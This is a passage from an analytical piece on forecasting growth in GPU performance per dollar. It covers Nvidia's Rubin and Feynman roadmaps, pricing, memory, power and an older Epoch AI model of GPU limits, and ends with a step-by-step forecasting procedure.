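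Price changes unrelated to engineering also make performance per dollar harder to extrapolate. Nvidia's gross margin was about 75% in the quarter to October 2026. If competition cut it to 50%, the same chip would sell for half the price and performance per dollar would double. The company expected its margin to fall to 71% to 72% in the next quarter, though because Rubin is in early production rather than because of competition.

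Rental prices, however, have recently risen. Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that some customers renewing multiyear rentals of H100-generation chips agreed to pay up to twice the original rate. Rents for the newer B300 had risen by more than 60% since its introduction. A customer who pays twice as much for the same chip gets half the performance per dollar, whatever the trend in purchase prices. Yet the price of a token had fallen by nearly 60% since May, so the trend a customer saw could depend on which chip they rented, or whether they bought tokens instead.

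Rubin will test whether the 49% trend continues. It has 2.3 times the performance of the B300 on Epoch AI's measure and came out a little over a year later, so it can cost about 50% more and stay on the trend.

### How much room each source of gain has left

**Shorter number formats** can add at most another factor of four, and Del Sozzo and colleagues call continued gains of this kind implausible. However, new formats took three to four years to spread widely in the past, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia's 4-bit hardware dates from 2024, so its adoption could still raise delivered speed into 2028.

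Nvidia has also made its chips faster at low-precision arithmetic by making them slower at higher precision. The B300 is 50% faster than the B200 in 4-bit arithmetic, although both use the same manufacturing process. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, attributes this to replacing higher-precision units with 4-bit ones. A designer can only do this while there are other units left to replace.

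**Specialised circuits** can't make matrix multiplication much more efficient, because tensor cores already spend about four fifths of their energy on the arithmetic. Building whole chips for one kind of job leaves more room for improvement. Nvidia now sells racks (cabinets of linked processors) of chips from the company Groq, which keep data on the processor. The Next Platform's *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia* (2026) lists 128 gigabytes of memory and 40,000 terabytes per second of bandwidth for a rack of 256 Groq chips. A rack of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs has 160 times the memory but only 1,400 terabytes per second of bandwidth. The Groq chips suit producing tokens step by step, while the GPUs hold the large models and long conversations.

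Designing a chip for a particular AI workload requires predicting what developers will run in two or three years. *AI+HW 2035* (2026) predicts major gains from tailoring hardware to AI, but identifies programmability and flexibility as the main difficulties. Nvidia unveiled the Rubin CPX, a chip for processing long inputs, in September 2025, but it was missing from the company's roadmap six months later.

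**Larger chips and more dies** make a GPU faster but add little performance per dollar, because the buyer pays for the extra silicon. This route also looks harder than it did in early 2026. The Rubin Ultra, due in 2027, was supposed to have four dies instead of two, but Tom's Hardware later reported SemiAnalysis's finding that Nvidia had cancelled the four-die version because it would be too hard to manufacture. Four dies of nearly the maximum size are difficult to connect and to cool. In April, TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026) had already pointed to a two-die version.

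Counting dies will become less useful after that. The Next Platform expects Feynman, Nvidia's 2028 generation, to use printing machines that expose 429 square millimetres at a time instead of 858. Feynman would then need eight dies to match the area of four current ones.

**Power** use has risen by about 9% a year among Nvidia's top GPUs, roughly a sixth of the growth in their 16-bit speed on a logarithmic scale. More power per chip helps customers who are short of chips, but not those who are short of electricity. Nvidia says that a 100-megawatt data centre can hold 40,000 Rubin GPUs, which is 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, including its share of the power used by the rest of the data centre. If the next GPU needed twice as much, the same data centre could hold only 20,000.

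*AI+HW 2035* says power and heat already limit AI performance directly. Its possible remedies include liquid cooling through tiny channels and power wiring on the back of the chip, but they are costly and hard to combine with stacked chips.

**Transistor density** is still increasing, though not at constant cost. Asterisk's *Moore’s law may be coming to an end* argues that the best available density kept growing exponentially, while density at the best available price stagnated more than a decade ago. TrendForce expects Rubin Ultra to use a version of the same 3-nanometre process as Rubin, so it will probably bring little improvement in density. UDN's *後黃仁勳時代 GPU平台推進出現雜音 輝達VR傳延後放量牽動台鏈* reports that the industry expects Feynman to use A16, a newer process from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC that puts the power wiring on the back of the chip.

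**Memory** can still improve, but improving it is expensive. Rubin's bandwidth is 19.2 terabytes per second, 2.4 times Blackwell's. That gain is well above the long-run trend but smaller than the 3.5-fold gain in 4-bit speed. To use the chip's full speed, a program therefore has to do about 900 operations on each 4-bit number it reads from memory, up from about 600 on Blackwell.

Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect* reports that Nvidia cut the planned memory bandwidth of a Rubin rack from 1,580 to 1,400 terabytes per second. AMD lists 23.3 terabytes per second for its competing chip, so Rubin's figure is not a physical limit. UDN reports that a shortage of the newest memory has pushed the main increase in Rubin production into the first half of 2027. But production can hardly have stalled, given how much Rubin hardware Nvidia has already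 sold.

### The 2022 model of GPU limits

In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu tried to calculate when GPUs would stop improving. Their model, in Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, uses data on 1,948 GPUs from 2006 to 2021. It explains a GPU's 32-bit speed, without tensor cores, from two quantities:

log₁₀(operations per second) = 10.07 + 0.92 × log₁₀(cores) − 0.40 × log₁₀(process size in nanometres)

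Hobbhahn and Besiroglu extended the trends in transistor size and number of cores until each reached a limit. Transistors stop shrinking at a size close to that of a silicon atom, between 0.7 and 3 nanometres. Designers can still add cores after that by using fewer transistors for each, until a core has too few to work well. The lowest figure in the data was 600,000 transistors per core. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu sampled 1,000 combinations of possible limits and trends. The median date was 2030 for the limit on transistor size and 2033 for the limit on transistors per core. In these projections, progress stops between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations per second.

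The formula has held up fairly well. For the H100, which has 16,896 cores and is made on a 4-nanometre process, it gives 52 trillion operations per second, compared with an actual 67 trillion. Rubin reaches 130 trillion (1.3 × 10¹⁴), which is already within the predicted range for the final limit. The top of that range is about eight times higher.

32-bit speed has grown more slowly than the model assumed. It took about four years to rise from 67 to 130 trillion operations per second, a doubling every 4.2 years instead of every 2.7, even though Rubin has two dies. Nvidia gave the chip space to tensor cores, which the model leaves out, so the slowdown does not show that the physical limit is close. In the tensor-core format that developers use in place of ordinary 32-bit numbers, Rubin does 2,000 trillion operations per second, twice the model's highest ceiling.

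The predicted dates are hard to test because process sizes are now marketing labels. The median limit in the model is 1.5 nanometres, and A16 is nominally a 1.6-nanometre process. If Feynman uses A16 in 2028, the label will have almost reached the limit two years early, while the transistors will still be much larger than 1.6 nanometres. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu knew that the label was not a real dimension, but it had closely tracked transistor size in the past.

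The second limit does not seem close either. Peddie's figures imply about 4 million transistors per core for the best gaming card of 2025, well above the minimum. The model was a reasonable forecast of ordinary 32-bit speed, but by 2022 that was already a poor measure of a chip's usefulness for AI. The model also excluded stacked chips, which Nvidia now plans to sell.

### The case for continued growth

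Much of the recent progress has come from connecting GPUs, so measures of single-chip speed don't capture it. Nvidia officially supported groups of eight H100s with linked memory, and raised this to 72 GPUs with Blackwell. A model spread over 72 GPUs can use the memory bandwidth of all of them at once, as long as the links between them are fast enough.

The effect shows up in measures of whole systems. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the first figure comes from a new index that also counts memory and communication between chips. NVIDIA projects a larger gain for Rubin, with a cost per token one-tenth that of the first Blackwell racks. This is a manufacturer's projection for one model under favourable conditions, but even half that gain would exceed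 the gain in arithmetic speed.

Nvidia's roadmap extends this approach with Feynman, which will stack GPU dies on top of each other (heise online, *Nvidia Feynman comes with stacked GPU dies and custom HBM*, 2026). Stacking shortens the connections between circuits and avoids the limit on the area of a single die. Processors are harder to stack than flash memory because they produce much more heat, which is hard to remove from the lower layers.

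Light could carry data further than copper wires can at the same speed. With optical links built into its switches, Nvidia could connect up to 1,152 GPUs, 16 times as many as in a Rubin rack, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* (2026). IEEE Spectrum says the eventual goal is for hundreds of servers to work like one giant GPU. Each GPU would still cost the same, so the gain per dollar depends on how much time the chips now spend waiting for each other.

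AI may also speed up chip design. Engineers could then release new chips more often, and could afford to design chips for smaller markets. If a new chip takes three years, half for design and half for manufacturing and testing, doubling the speed of design would cut the total by only a quarter, to two years and three months. The trend data do not yet show a separate effect from faster design with AI. Nvidia has cut the development time of its CPUs from four years to two, but Tom's Hardware thinks it probably did so by adding a second design team.

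### The case for a slowdown

Several of the largest past gains came from sources that can add little more, such as tensor cores and shorter number formats. Further gains would have to come mostly from denser transistors, better memory and better connections, which have improved more slowly or cost more. GPU progress could therefore slow as disk progress did, even without a single hard limit like the thermal limit on disks.

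Nvidia's plan to sell Rubin Ultra in Kyber, a new rack with 144 GPUs, has also reportedly run into trouble. *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) reports SemiAnalysis's claims that problems with a large circuit board inside the rack have delayed it, and that Nvidia dropped a stopgap design after customers objected. Nvidia denies the delay. Suppliers quoted in *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* (Tu, 2026) did not expect it to change the chip roadmap.

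If SemiAnalysis is right about both Kyber and the cancelled four-die chip, a 2027 rack will have 144 dies, the same as a Rubin rack, instead of the planned 576. The original plan was for 144 GPUs with four dies each, and the fallback is 72 GPUs with two each. Performance gains over Rubin would then have to come from faster memory and modest improvements to the chip. Copper links are also near their limit. Hardwareluxx reports that Nvidia cut the speed of Rubin's copper links from 3.6 to 3.0 terabytes per second because the signals were not clean enough.

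*Can the Cloud Drive?* (2026), a study of whether remote computers could steer cars, shows how to build a slowdown into a forecast. It lets the growth rate r fall gradually from a starting value r₀ to a long-run value r∞:

r(t) = r∞ + (r₀ − r∞) × e^(−λ(t − t₀))

The constant λ sets how quickly growth slows. The study projects that GPUs will be 7 times as fast as the 2025 B300 by 2030 and 56 times as fast by 2040. Average growth is therefore 48% a year in the first five years and 23% a year in the next ten. The study measures past growth at 64% a year. If growth continued at that rate, GPUs would be about 12 times as fast as the B300 by 2030 and 1,700 times as fast by 2040.

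The choice of slowdown changes the 2030 figure by less than a factor of two and the 2040 figure by a factor of 30. The form of the curve is an assumption, so the study does not prove that growth will slow. Its estimate of past growth is probably too high. It lists 3,750 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the B300, while Del Sozzo and colleagues' data give 2,500 trillion. Using the lower figure would reduce the growth rate to 52%.

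Growth in performance per dollar seems more likely to fall below 49% a year than to rise above it, because longer records show slower growth and the 2027 products look weaker than Nvidia planned. The most obvious way this forecast could be wrong is if Nvidia's margins fall sharply.

### A forecasting procedure

The steps below apply to any of these trends. As an example, suppose someone trains models in 16-bit arithmetic and wants to know how much more computation a dollar will buy in four years.

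1. **Choose the measure that matches the use.** Fix the number format, decide whether to count sparsity, and use the price the buyer actually pays, whether for purchase or rental. Here the measure is 16-bit operations per second per dollar of purchase price, without sparsity. Someone who sells tokens should measure tokens per dollar instead.

2. **Separate hardware from quantity.** Forecast performance per dollar, budgets and training time one at a time, and multiply the results at the end. The example needs only the first.

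3. **Fit the longest consistent record, then take out one-time jumps.** The MIT data give 41% a year over 18 years, which multiplies performance per dollar by about 485. Removing a sixfold jump for tensor cores leaves a factor of about 80, or 28% a year. As a check, speed on tensor cores alone has grown 44% a year since 2017. Dividing by price growth of 15% to 23% a year gives 17% to 25%, so 28% is not too pessimistic. The central forecast for four years is 1.28⁴ = 2.7.

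4. **Widen the range.** Use the volatility of similar technologies, not just the error of the fit. With the same volatility as in the earlier calculation from the MIT data, the 90% range is a factor of 2.8 either way, or from about 1 to about 7.

5. **Name the next limit and estimate when it will matter.** List the sources of past growth and write down how large a factor each could still contribute. If the forecast needs more than they can supply, lower it. For 16-bit arithmetic, die size is already a limit, and Feynman in 2028 is the next planned chance for a large gain in density. Growth before then depends heavily on price.

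6. **Decide in advance what would change the forecast.** Rubin's actual selling price, the number of dies in Rubin Ultra and the arrival of stacked chips in 2028 would all be informative. If Rubin costs more than 1.6 times as much as the B300, for example, a buyer who needs 16-bit arithmetic gets no improvement per dollar from switching.
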